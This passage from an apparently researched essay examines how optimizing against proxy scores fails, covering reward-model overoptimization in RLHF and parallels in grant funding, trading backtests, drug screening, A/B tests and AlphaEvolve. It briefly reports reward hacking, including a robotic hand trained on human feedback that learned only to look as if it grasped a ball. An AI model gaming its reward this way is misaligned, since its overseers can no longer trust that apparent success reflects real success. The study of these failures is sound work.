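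In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a combination of proxies did worse than a single proxy. They used the lower of two scores from proxies built on different base models. After reinforcement learning, AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 61 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent when training used one proxy. The combination had only two members, so this doesn't contradict Coste and colleagues' result for five, but it shows that taking the lowest score isn't a reliable fix. None of these combinations removes an error that all the proxies share.

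Developers can correct shared errors by pausing optimization to collect preferences on the new answers and retrain the proxy before continuing. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total movement d into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold reward, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round. Because of the logarithm, going from one round to two would help as much as going from ten to twenty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in later work, where repeated retraining slowed overoptimization but each round helped less than the one before.

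## How well do the reward-model results carry over to institutions?

The broad pattern probably carries over to institutions: a score built on limited evidence stops tracking the goal after enough searching, and better evidence allows more searching before that happens. The experiments' numbers are much less likely to carry over, because institutions choose among different options, use different scores and have far less evidence. Each part of the experiments has a rough counterpart in a grant office that ranks research proposals by a score.

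| Experiment | Grant office | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sampled from a language model | Ordinary proposals | Close, unless applicants revise their proposals to raise the score |
| Reward model | The score for ranking proposals | Close if the office fitted the score to past results, loose if a committee chose the formula |
| Preference comparisons | Past projects with known results | Loose, because there are few of them and the office funded them all |
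| Gold reward | What the office wants from research | Loose, because nobody can look it up |

In the best-of-n experiments, the proxy score did not influence what the language model wrote, so the thousandth answer was no more tailored to the score than the first. Research proposals are similar if applicants simply write up what they already wanted to study.

A reward model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, so it can pick up accidental patterns, such as a link between length and quality. Many institutional scores are formulas with perhaps five weighted criteria, which leave little room for such patterns. When these scores fail, the more likely reason is that their designers left something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommender that ignored diversity and well-being is therefore probably a better guide to how they fail than the reward-model curves.

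Some institutions do fit scores to past choices. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes work by Kireyev and colleagues on 153 idea contests with more than 74,000 submissions. They combined a language model's ratings with past expert ratings to predict which submissions the sponsors would choose as finalists. Someone using these predictions could find every finalist after reviewing 28.4 percent fewer submissions than someone using the experts' average scores. Most of the improvement came from re-weighting the experts' ratings to match the sponsors' preferences. But the sponsors' choices are themselves a proxy for what the sponsors hoped to gain from the ideas.

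The evidence behind the scores differs more. In the experiments, the gold model judged both answers in every pair. A grant office sees results only for the projects it funded, so it can't tell whether the ones it rejected would have done better. One advantage is that its evidence comes from high-scoring proposals, where reward models often lack data.

The gold reward is the hardest part to match in an institution. Gao and colleagues could compute it for any answer and see where it peaked. A grant office might count citations after ten years, but citations are another proxy. Human judgments can mislead too. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

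### A grant office with 600 past comparisons

Suppose a grant office has taken 600 pairs of past projects, judged which project in each pair turned out better, and fitted a score to these judgments. The office used to score 100 proposals and fund the best. With AI, it can find and score 10,000 distinct proposals.

By loose analogy with Aouad and colleagues' formula, most of the extra search would add little. In their theory, comparisons give no information about options that weren't compared, so the limit set by the data depends on N, the number of relevant past projects the comparisons cover. The KL limit for best-of-n reaches that limit when n, the number of candidates searched, is about 2.7 times N.

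Six hundred comparisons could cover 1,200 projects, each compared once, or as few as 36, each compared with nearly all the others. If all the projects are relevant, the data become the tighter limit at about 3,300 proposals with 1,200 projects and at about 100 with 36. If only a tenth of the 1,200 are relevant, the first figure falls to about 330. So a few hundred proposals is a reasonable middle guess.

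Beyond that width, the search would still seem to be improving. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 300 scores is on average about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above. The winning score would be about a third further above the mean, but the option chosen would have little or no extra value.

These numbers illustrate the formula and are not estimates for a real grant office. Read literally, the theory predicts no gain, because every new proposal lies outside the past comparisons. To apply it, we have to treat each past project as a kind of project and assume that every new proposal belongs to one of those kinds. The theory also gives only an upper limit on the gain. Its guarantee of what a selector can achieve contains an unknown constant, which depends on how noisy the comparisons are.

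The theory also assumes that values are normally distributed, but a few breakthroughs may be worth more than all other research combined. Whether hard selection backfires depends critically on the tail of the proxy's error, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also prove. Assuming a distribution for convenience can therefore largely determine the answer.

The assumption that values are independent may matter even more. Suppose a project's value is a weighted sum of five things that the office can measure. Six hundred comparisons could be enough to estimate the five weights fairly well, and the score might then rank a million new proposals almost as reliably as a hundred. The danger would then be that the weighted sum stops describing value at the extremes, which 600 comparisons of ordinary projects might not reveal.

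A more flexible score needs more evidence, and Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The variety of the evidence probably matters too. Aouad and colleagues' smallest training set had 600 comparisons, all between answers to two prompts, and they enlarged it by adding prompts. A grant office that kept adding comparisons within cell biology might gain less than their results suggest.

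### Safeguards that the experiments lacked

Best-of-n selects the answer with the highest score, whatever its content, but a grant office can require a proposal to pass separate tests of scientific merit, feasibility and cost. This is similar to ranking answers by the lowest score they get from several reward models, which prevented overoptimization in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments. The office's tests may even be better in one respect, because they cover different parts of the goal, while those reward models all estimated the same thing. But if the office adds the criteria into a single total, it loses most of this protection, because a very high score for merit can make up for an unworkable budget.

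The law rules out some options regardless of their scores. For example, a funder may be unable to pay for a medical trial that lacks ethical approval, even if the forecast is promising. Such laws help only with dangers that lawmakers anticipated.

AI may also produce fairly familiar options. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health (NIH). They estimated how much researchers had used language models from word patterns in the abstracts, then measured how far each abstract's content was from work the same agency had funded the year before.

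Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a drop in the distinctiveness of grant abstracts of about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and about 4 for NIH awards. The pattern held when comparing grants from the same scientist. It probably reflects more than wording, because rewriting abstracts from 2021 with a language model barely changed their distinctiveness.

A score is most reliable for proposals like those it was built on, so this convergence should make extremal failures somewhat less likely. But a shift of 4 or 5 points in the typical proposal still leaves plenty of unusual ones, and a wide search might select one.

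### What revising the score can repair

An institution can change its score after bad results, much as developers retrain a reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for retraining covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each round:

gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Each round covers a distance of d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) under the reinforcement-learning formula. Summed over k rounds, the gain is β·d·log k more than from covering d in a single round, and this extra term is the contribution of revision. For the grant office, d would represent how far its funded projects have moved from the kind it used to fund. A round ends when the office rebuilds its score using results from the latest projects.

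With invented values of α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and d = 10, the formula gives:

| Rounds (k) | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 3.00 |

Revision greatly reduces the loss from β, which is mainly extremal, but doesn't reduce the regressional shortfall in α. If the score rises by 0.6 for each unit of d, the predicted gain is 6, and even ten rounds of revision produce only half of that. To deal with the remaining shortfall, the office has to discount its scores or measure proposals better.

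The formula can't hold for very frequent revision, because it implies that gold reward grows without limit as k increases. It also assumes that α and β stay the same, so each new score must be as good as the first even though the proposals are less familiar.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining, collecting new preferences on answers to 1,000 prompts in each round. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed, but improvements were small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The most reliable method trained each proxy on all the data collected so far and restarted the language model from its original state.

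Starting each round from the previous round's model worked badly. In one version, average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though each round used a new proxy. This suggests that switching to a better score may not undo the effects of a bad one. It doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' formula, because the formula divides a fixed distance among the rounds, while Wolf and colleagues trained for the full number of steps in every round.

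Institutions often have trouble starting over with a new measure. By the time a funder revises its score, laboratories may have hired staff and bought equipment to suit the old one. Officials may also resist the change. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) draws on older sociological work arguing that institutions rely on formal indicators because they are easy to read and defend. That gives officials a reason to keep an indicator even if it tracks the goal poorly.

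Institutions also learn much more slowly than the researchers did. If the grant office funds 20 projects a year, it gets at most 20 new results a year, often after a long delay. Those results form 190 pairs, but they still cover only 20 projects. By the earlier rule of thumb, they would support widening the search by only about 50 proposals.

### Proposals that AI refines against the score

Wider search becomes more dangerous when someone uses the score to improve proposals as well as to choose among them. Suppose an AI system keeps revising a proposal, and each accepted revision raises its score by a tenth of a standard deviation. After 60 accepted revisions, a proposal that started at the average scores 6 standard deviations above it. If proposals were independent and their scores normally distributed, about one in a billion would score that high. An office that counted the 60 revisions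 as 60 options would badly underestimate how extreme its choice was.

Refinement isn't always worse than sampling at the same score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning, the closest counterpart to refinement, reached a higher peak than best-of-n sampling. But they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, whereas human applicants and their consultants can do so.

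Refining a proposal to raise its score requires some knowledge of how it is scored. An applicant with access to the scoring software could test hundreds of drafts, but one who sees only the published criteria has to guess. Keeping the software private therefore makes this harder, although an applicant using a language model trained on many successful proposals might guess fairly well.

Qian and colleagues' results provide weak evidence that AI helps applicants more with the proxy than with the goal. In proposals from two universities, moving from low to high AI use was associated with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of NIH funding. Among NIH grants nationally, it was associated with about 5 percent more papers but no significant increase in highly cited ones. At NSF, AI use had no detectable link with funding success or the number of papers. The findings are correlations and cover only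 the first year or two after each award, when important work may not have appeared yet.

### Institutions that share the same errors

If funders' scores had independent errors, a proposal that one funder overrated would probably get a more accurate score from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' errors are far from independent. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

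Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of this agreement is presumably correct, since unsuitable applicants should do badly everywhere, but the models' departures from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

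The simulation concerns people whom every firm rejects, and it doesn't test what happens at the top of a longer list. Still, shared errors could lead many funders to choose the same overrated kind of project at once. They could also keep funders from discovering the mistake, because nobody sees how the better kind would have turned out if everyone rejects it.

For the same reason, a second language model is a weaker check than it seems. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

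### Who has applied these ideas to organizations?

MIT Sloan Management Review's *What AI Can Teach Us About Designing Better KPIs* makes the comparison directly for key performance indicators, the measures companies use to judge their own work, and recommends four techniques from machine learning: stopping optimization early, adding randomness, keeping measures simple when data or oversight is limited, and adding constraints that discourage extreme solutions.

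One of its examples fits the argument about extreme choices well. Intel long treated processor speed as its main measure, then found that pushing it further made chips overheat and use too much power while actual performance improved less and less. But many of the other cases involve gaming, which is a separate problem. At Wells Fargo, for example, employees opened millions of unauthorized accounts to meet sales targets.

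The article argues from examples and reports no test of whether companies that adopted all four techniques did better. It also acknowledges that people have agency and complex motives that algorithms lack. Early stopping is also difficult in practice. An engineer stops training when performance on separate data starts to fall, but a grant office with 600 comparisons can't set many aside. If it held back 120 and used them repeatedly to choose between scoring formulas, it would start choosing formulas that happened to do well on those 120.

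*Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats the supervision of AI, the loss of learning on the job and the failure of metrics as connected problems. It describes a model by Athey and colleagues in which giving an AI system formal authority reduces workers' incentive to gather information. An organization may then do better to leave decisions to people, even if the AI predicts more accurately. The reward-model experiments have no equivalent of this effect, because the gold model scores answers the same way however much the researchers rely on the proxy. In a grant office, the staff who check how past projects turned out might put in less effort once the score determines the decisions.

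*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* is more hopeful, arguing that the outcome depends on how much effort verification takes, which AI could change. If AI made it easy to check whether past findings hold up, the grant office could judge many past projects whose results it never examined. With ten times as many relevant projects to learn from, it could, by the same rough rule, support a search about ten times as wide.

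## What happened when traders tested many strategies?

Traders and researchers who tested many strategies on past prices often found excellent results that mostly disappeared afterwards. The winning strategy's score clearly overstates its later performance, but there is much less evidence that testing more strategies led anyone to choose a worse one.

Trading is a close natural test of the argument about wide search. A trading firm wants future profit but has to choose a strategy now. As a proxy, it uses the result of a *backtest*, which simulates how a strategy would have performed on past prices. A computer can run and record thousands of backtests, and the firm sees real results within months or years, much sooner than a city learns the effects of a new road.

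Traders usually score a strategy by its *Sharpe ratio*, which is the strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A strategy that beats government bonds by 6 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

### How few trials produce an impressive backtest

*Backtest overfitting* means choosing a strategy because it fits accidents in the past data. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), Bailey, Borwein and colleagues calculated how easily this happens when every strategy is worthless, meaning its true Sharpe ratio is zero.

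Over y years of data, a worthless strategy's average annual return differs from zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√y times that of a single year's return. Its measured Sharpe ratio therefore has a standard deviation of about 1/√y. The best of n independent strategies should score about

(expected best of n normal scores) ÷ √y.

If 45 strategies all earn nothing on average, the best backtest is still expected to land about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. With five years of data, one standard deviation of the annual Sharpe ratio is about 1/√5, or 0.45, so the best backtest should have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.0. The same formula gives the figures below for wider searches.

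| Worthless strategies tested (n) | Expected best Sharpe ratio on five years of data | Years of data that would lower it to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 45 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 15 |

A firm that uses AI to test 10,000 strategies instead of 45 needs about three times as much price history to keep the best result from a worthless strategy from looking any better. But it can't generate more history, and older prices may come from a market that worked differently.

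These figures assume that the strategies are independent, and many are near-copies of each other. But combining signals widens a search more than it seems to. Robert Novy-Marx, a finance researcher, found that combining the best k of n signals biases a backtest almost as much as picking the single best of nᵏ signals. Combining the best three of 100 signals therefore creates almost as much bias as picking the best one of a million.

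When every strategy is worthless, overfitting doesn't make the choice any worse. The top-ranked strategy will earn zero on average, as would one picked at random, so its shortfall from its test results is purely regressional.

Bailey and colleagues also simulated cases in which harder selection did lower later performance. In one, a strategy's accumulated gains tended to drift back toward a long-run level, closing half the gap in about 138 periods. The strategies with the best backtests had risen furthest above that level, so they tended to lose the most afterward. This is true overoptimization, and Bailey and colleagues suggest that crowded trades and bursting bubbles could cause it in real markets.

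### Two records of later performance

Quantopian ran an online platform where people wrote and backtested trading strategies. Its researchers Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) compared the backtests of 888 strategies with the strategies' performance on at least six months of later data, according to Quantpedia's *Quantopian’s Academic Paper About In vs. Out-of-Sample Performance of Trading Algorithms*. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later performance (R² < 0.025).

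That R² implies a correlation below 0.16. If scores were normally distributed, picking the best of ten backtests would raise the expected later Sharpe ratio by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation, and picking the best of 888 would raise it by at most about half. So the wider search might still help a little.

The backtests may have been somewhat more informative than this suggests, because six months of trading is a poor measure of the goal. A worthless strategy's Sharpe ratio over that period has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so even a perfect measure of a strategy's merit would have predicted the later results badly.

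Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtests a user ran, the further a strategy's later performance fell short of its backtest. A machine-learning model that used many features of each backtest, including volatility and the frequency of extreme returns, was a better proxy for later performance, with an R² of 0.17 on strategies it had not been trained on. A portfolio based on its predictions did significantly better than one of the strategies with the highest backtest Sharpe ratios. They caution that the model may only have learned which kinds of strategy suited that period.

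The second record covers strategies that investment banks sold to clients. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez studied 215 of them, with an average of 10.7 years of backtest data and 4.6 years of live data. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) reports that the median fall in Sharpe ratio from backtest to live was 73 percent. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. Only 18 strategies did as well live as in their backtests, and 65 had negative live Sharpe ratios.

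The most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their backtested Sharpe ratio than the simplest ones. Overfitting would produce this gap, because each extra setting multiplies the number of versions a designer can try, and seven on-off settings allow 128 versions.

### Did more testing lead to worse choices?

To show overoptimization, a strategy from a wide search has to do worse in live trading than one from a narrower search. A fall from backtest to live trading isn't enough, because the same kind of gap can grow while the choices improve. As the city widened its search, its winning schemes got better but fell further short of their forecasts.

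The Quantopian data come closer to allowing this comparison, because the platform recorded both the amount of backtesting and the later results. But Wiecki and colleagues emphasize the relationship between backtesting and the shortfall, which could grow simply because more testing raises the backtest score. Even a direct comparison of later results would be hard to interpret, since users may run more backtests when their original idea is poor.

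Wiecki and colleagues' data also provide some evidence against the simulated kind of overoptimization, in which the best past performers tend to reverse. Such reversals would make backtest and later Sharpe ratios negatively correlated. They found only very weak correlations, which they interpreted as support for the simulations without reversals.

The bank data don't include the number of versions each bank tried, so complexity has to stand in for search width. The published result is also the percentage fall in the Sharpe ratio, not the live ratio itself. Still, a gap of 30 percentage points is large. If simple strategies lost 60 percent and complex ones lost 90 percent, for example, the complex ones would need backtests four times as good to do equally well live. So the most complex strategies quite possibly did do worse live, though this could also be because they cost more to trade.

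The fall in both datasets could also be partly due to changing markets and to the 2008–09 crash, which many of the banks' live periods included or followed. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports a check on the crash's effect that compared only the three years before and after each launch. The median fall was still 62 percent, so the crash probably explains little of it.

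The other explanation is that a strategy exploited a real pattern until enough competitors copied it and the profit disappeared. In that case, the backtest was accurate about the past, and better statistics would not have prevented the loss. Imitation should usually erode profits gradually, whereas an overfitted strategy underperforms its backtest from the first day of trading, but a few years of returns may be too noisy to tell the two apart.

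Even without overoptimization, an investor who takes a backtest at face value can repeat the city's mistake by comparing an inflated forecast with something outside the search. For example, the investor might sell an index fund to buy a strategy that is actually worse.

### Correcting for the number of trials

The most common safeguard is to choose a strategy using one part of the data and test it on another part, the *held-out data*. This works well for a single strategy. But if a firm tests 20 independent, worthless strategies this way, each with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. For this reason, Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) warn in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* that holding out data doesn't by itself control for the number of trials.

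A second safeguard raises the passing score as the number of trials grows. The *deflated Sharpe ratio* first estimates how high the best of N worthless strategies would score:

threshold = (standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios) × (expected best of N normal scores).

It then estimates the probability that the winner's true Sharpe ratio exceeds this threshold, accounting for the length of the data and how far returns depart from a normal distribution. Users typically require a probability of at least 0.95. With the same spread of results, the Sharpe ratio threshold for 10,000 trials is about 1.5 times the threshold for 100.

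The correction requires an honest count of the strategies tested, and Bailey, Borwein and colleagues complain that researchers almost never report one. It can also reject good strategies, because the spread in the formula includes real differences between strategies as well as luck. Testing many truly terrible strategies therefore raises the threshold for a good one.

Neither safeguard detects a backtest that uses information from the future. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, deliberately built a strategy that used the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the period used for selection and 51.5 in the held-out period, and its deflated score was a perfect 1.00. Gencay's remedy is to prevent the search from using such information.

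### Strategies written by language models

Language models can now propose, test and revise strategies without human involvement. *Chain-of-Alpha*, a 2025 system for generating trading signals, sets minimum standards for candidates and then keeps those that best predicted past returns, which is almost exactly the procedure in the argument about extreme choices. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes this kind of generation as a search process prone to overfitting.

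Gencay had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write 100 complete strategies for trading US stocks, and recorded 102 trials in all. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in 2017–2021, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks. The deflated threshold, which accounts for the number of trials, was 1.21. The estimated probability that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeded this threshold was 0.86, which was too low to pass the test. In 2022–2025 its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. It returned 4.7 percent over those four years, while holding all the stocks returned 40.8 percent.

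The same study includes an unplanned comparison of search widths. Five shorter runs, each with 18 recorded trials, produced strategies with later Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, all better than the winner of the 102-trial search. Overoptimization would produce this pattern, but the evidence is very weak. The 95 percent confidence interval for that winner's Sharpe ratio ran from −0.80 to 1.14, and the five short runs all settled on the same type of strategy, so they are closer to one result than to five. Another version of the search, with only 21 trials, lost money.

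Gencay also estimated how often the top-ranked strategy in one part of the 2017–2021 data would fall below the median candidate in the rest. For the 102-trial search, the estimate was about 1 percent. The backtest seems to have ranked the candidates fairly well, but most of them were bad.

In *Hard to Fool*, Zhang (2026) used a stricter procedure. A language model proposed trading rules, fixed code tested them on two successive periods, and a third period could be used for only one test. One rule, which sold options on a technology-heavy fund of large US stocks on Mondays and Tuesdays, had Sharpe ratios of 2.94 and 3.34 in the first two periods. Its ratio fell to 0.26 in the third, and Zhang rejected it.

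Some of Zhang's other results show errors that counting trials can't fix. In a test of 232 simple rules for trading exchange-traded funds, only four passed the first stage. Some of the four bought after a 20-day rise and others after a 20-day fall, so the direction of past prices evidently didn't matter. The rules passed because almost any purchase made money in that period. Zhang tested three of them on the next period, and all three failed.

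Another strategy sold same-day protection against falls in the US stock market. Before costs, it made money in 95 percent of sessions, but it lost heavily when a sudden shock hit. A search that ranks strategies by their backtests will favor strategies like this one if the test period contains few shocks. A wider search could plausibly do harm by giving the highest scores to strategies with large hidden risks.

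Language models add a further difficulty because their training data may cover the test period. If a model was trained on news from 2023, its results for 2023 are not a fair test, even if its developers held back that year's prices. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, designed a test to avoid such leaks and ran six models as trading agents 91 times. No run produced a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain, and the agents' choices were no better than random stocks from the same sector. Wang tested the agents' trading decisions, not selection from a long list, so the result provides little evidence about search width.

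Other studies are more positive. *Alpha-R1* (2025) uses a language model to screen trading signals and reports deflated Sharpe ratios, though some fall below 0.95 under its most cautious count of trials. The paper attributes this to having only one year of test data and relies mainly on direct comparisons with other methods. *AQuA* (2026), a system that proposes new experiments using records of its earlier ones, reports a Sharpe ratio of 2.50 on held-out US stock data and about 2.0 when repeatedly tested on successive periods. These results are excellent, but Zhang's rule looked even better in its second period, so a live trading record would be much more convincing.

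## What happened when science, engineering and online products tested more candidates?

Wider searches mostly helped in drug screening, and an AI-driven search did well in Google's data centers. In both fields, people could check the winners against something close to the goal. AI-written research ideas were rated above human ideas before anyone carried them out, but lost that lead once researchers did. In online experiments, the value of trying more ideas depends on how common very large gains are.

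| Case | Proxy | Goal | Search width | Later test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug screening | Computed fit between molecule and protein | A molecule that really binds | 99 million molecules, then 1.7 billion | Laboratory tests of 44 and 1,521 molecules | Hit rate doubled |
| Online experiments | Gain measured in a short test | A lasting gain | Limited by the number of users | A repeat test or a launch | Depends on how gains vary |
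| Data-center scheduling | Performance in a simulator | More usable computing capacity | Typically thousands of programs | More than a year in production | 0.7 percent of capacity recovered |
| Research ideas | Reviewers' ratings of proposals | Good research | 4,000 AI ideas per topic, mostly repeats | 43 completed projects | AI ideas lost their lead |

### Drug screening with billions of molecules

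Chemists looking for a new drug often start with a protein and search for small molecules that bind to it. *Docking* software fits a model of each molecule into a pocket in the protein and scores the fit. The chemists then make some of the high-scoring molecules and test in a laboratory whether they bind. The docking score is the proxy, and binding is the immediate goal. The *hit rate* is the share of tested molecules that bind.

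Until about 2016, chemists could choose from roughly 3.5 million molecules that suppliers had in stock. Suppliers now also list molecules that nobody has made but that they could easily make to order. By 2023, they listed more than 29 billion of these.

Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three proteins, then compared the scores of random subsets of different sizes, starting at 100,000 molecules. Above a million molecules, each tenfold increase improved the scores of the top 5,000 by a roughly constant amount, with no sign of levelling off. The scores therefore seem to have a somewhat longer upper tail than a bell curve, for which each tenfold increase would help slightly less than the one before.

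For two of the proteins, chemists had already tested about 500 molecules from across the range of scores. The share that bound, or hit rate, rose as scores improved and then levelled off, so score differences among the top molecules mattered little. Larger libraries contained more molecules in this top range, and more varied ones. *G protein-coupled receptors*, a review, reports that 24 percent of the molecules chosen from one search of 138 million were hits. Only an estimated one in 873 of all the molecules docked in that search would bind reasonably strongly. The two figures may use different cutoffs, but the gap is large enough to show that the score helped identify molecules that bind.

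### False positives at the top of the list

The scores were misleading at the top of the list. When Lyu and colleagues docked 1.3 billion molecules against one of the proteins, over 98 percent of the top 100 molecules had falsely good scores because the software had modelled them with hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. Such errors almost disappeared below the top 100,000.

To explain this, Lyu and colleagues suppose that one molecule in 100,000 outranks every genuine candidate because of a flaw in the scoring. A library of a million molecules contains ten of these, which take up a tenth of the top 100, while a library of a billion contains 10,000, more than enough to fill it. The problem closely resembles the misplaced decimal point in the city's road forecasts, but it really happened.

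These errors are hard to prevent. They are so rare that the trial runs chemists do before a large search are unlikely to reveal them. They also vary between proteins, so fixing one flaw doesn't protect the next search. For one protein, the software favored molecules bent into strained shapes, while for another it underestimated the energy needed to pull a molecule out of water.

A laboratory that can run only 100 tests and always picks the top 100 molecules could therefore get fewer hits from a larger library even though its best scores would be higher, which would be true overoptimization. Lyu and colleagues suggest instead testing 20 molecules from the top 100, 20 from ranks 101 to 1,000, and so on down to rank one million. In their simulations of large libraries, this reduced the share of false positives among the tested molecules from 100 percent to between 25 and 50 percent.

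This is similar to quantilizing, but it sacrifices few hits here because the hit rate is about the same throughout the top region. Rescoring the top molecules with different software also helps if the second program has different flaws. Neither method helps with ordinary errors that make a score somewhat too high, because molecules with these errors appear throughout the list.

### Did larger libraries produce more real hits?

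*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared two searches for molecules that block β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme. The smaller search docked 99 million molecules and tested 44 in the laboratory. The larger one docked 1.7 billion and tested 1,521. The larger search had twice the hit rate, and its hits were more potent and more varied. It also found 50 times as many working molecules, but most of that increase came from testing 35 times as many.

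The doubled hit rate is less certain than it sounds. According to medchemash's blog post *Virtual screening validated*, five of the 44 molecules tested in the smaller search worked. With so few tests, that search's true hit rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 4 to 25 percent.

*Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports a similar comparison for a different protein. A search of 2.6 billion molecules produced more potent hits than a search of 7 million, and only the larger search found molecules that measurably switched the protein on or off. But the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library. Together, the two comparisons are reasonably good evidence that wider searches helped, despite the false positives among the top-scoring molecules.

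Most of this growth had little to do with AI. Suppliers listed more molecules, and conventional docking software scored them. One of Lyu and colleagues' searches took about 740,000 hours of computing time. AI has a larger role in some newer searches. *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* (2025) describes models that use the scores of a million docked molecules to predict which others are likely to score well, so the docking software can skip most of the library. These predictions are a proxy for the docking score, which is itself a proxy.

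Searches may soon become much wider. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* puts the number of purchasable molecules at close to 100 billion. At Lyu and colleagues' illustrative false-positive rate of one in 100,000, a library of that size would contain about a million false positives, enough to fill every rank from which they suggest picking molecules. Chemists would have to pick from further down the list or find a better filter.

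### Online experiments and very large gains

Companies test changes to websites and apps with *A/B tests*, which show the old version to some users and the new version to others. The proxy is the gain measured during the test, and the goal is a lasting gain for the business. Because a company has a limited number of users, it must choose between testing a few ideas precisely and many ideas roughly.

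In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) model how to screen ideas when their true gains may be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. They argue that trying more ideas is worthwhile in that case.

Suppose a company tests ideas on its users and adopts the one with the best result. It has enough users to test ten ideas with a standard error of 0.5 each. If it tests 1,000 instead, each idea gets a hundredth as many users, and the standard error rises tenfold to 5.

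If true gains are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of ten ideas is worth about 1.4 more than an average idea, but the best-scoring of 1,000 is worth only about 0.6 more. The wider search does worse because its tests are so much noisier. If instead an idea's true gain exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)², the best-scoring of ten is worth about 4.6 on average, and the best-scoring of 1,000 is worth about 50. The wider search does better in this case because the best of 1,000 ideas is usually worth more than 30, which stands out even in a rough test.

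Hard selection is therefore useful when gains are heavy-tailed, but not when errors are. The next table swaps the two distributions in the earlier example, so that the goal is heavy-tailed and the error is normally distributed.

| Share of options accepted | Average score | Average goal if the error is heavy-tailed | Average goal if the goal is heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
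| 2.8% | 4.5 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.56% | 7.7 | 0.6 | 7.1 |
| 0.08% | 15.4 | 0.3 | 15.1 |

The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so a company can't tell from them whether its best results are breakthroughs or mistakes. It can find out by testing the winners again on new users.

Online tests are probably on the favorable side of this comparison because each result is an average over many users, which usually makes the random error close to normal even if individual users behave erratically. But extra clicks during a two-week test may not lead to extra profit over a year, and adding users doesn't make clicks a better measure of profit.

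*Ranking by Lifts* (2024) points out that Azevedo and colleagues do not consider false discoveries or the cost of implementing changes. A company that launched every promising idea might therefore spend a lot on changes that do nothing. AI could widen these searches by writing thousands of versions of a web page, but it can't supply more users to test them on.

### A scheduling rule for Google's data centers

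In May 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve computer programs. An engineer provides a starting program and code that scores any version of it. The language models propose changes, the scoring code tests each new version, and a database stores the results to inform further proposals. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write in *AlphaEvolve* that thousands of samples from the language models are enough, whereas an earlier system used millions. Because the system keeps refining its best programs, even a few thousand versions can amount to a very intensive search.

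One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to improve Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, a machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, which strands that capacity. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that would strand less of it. The proxy was how well a rule performed in a simulator of Google's data centers running past workloads, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaEvolve*.

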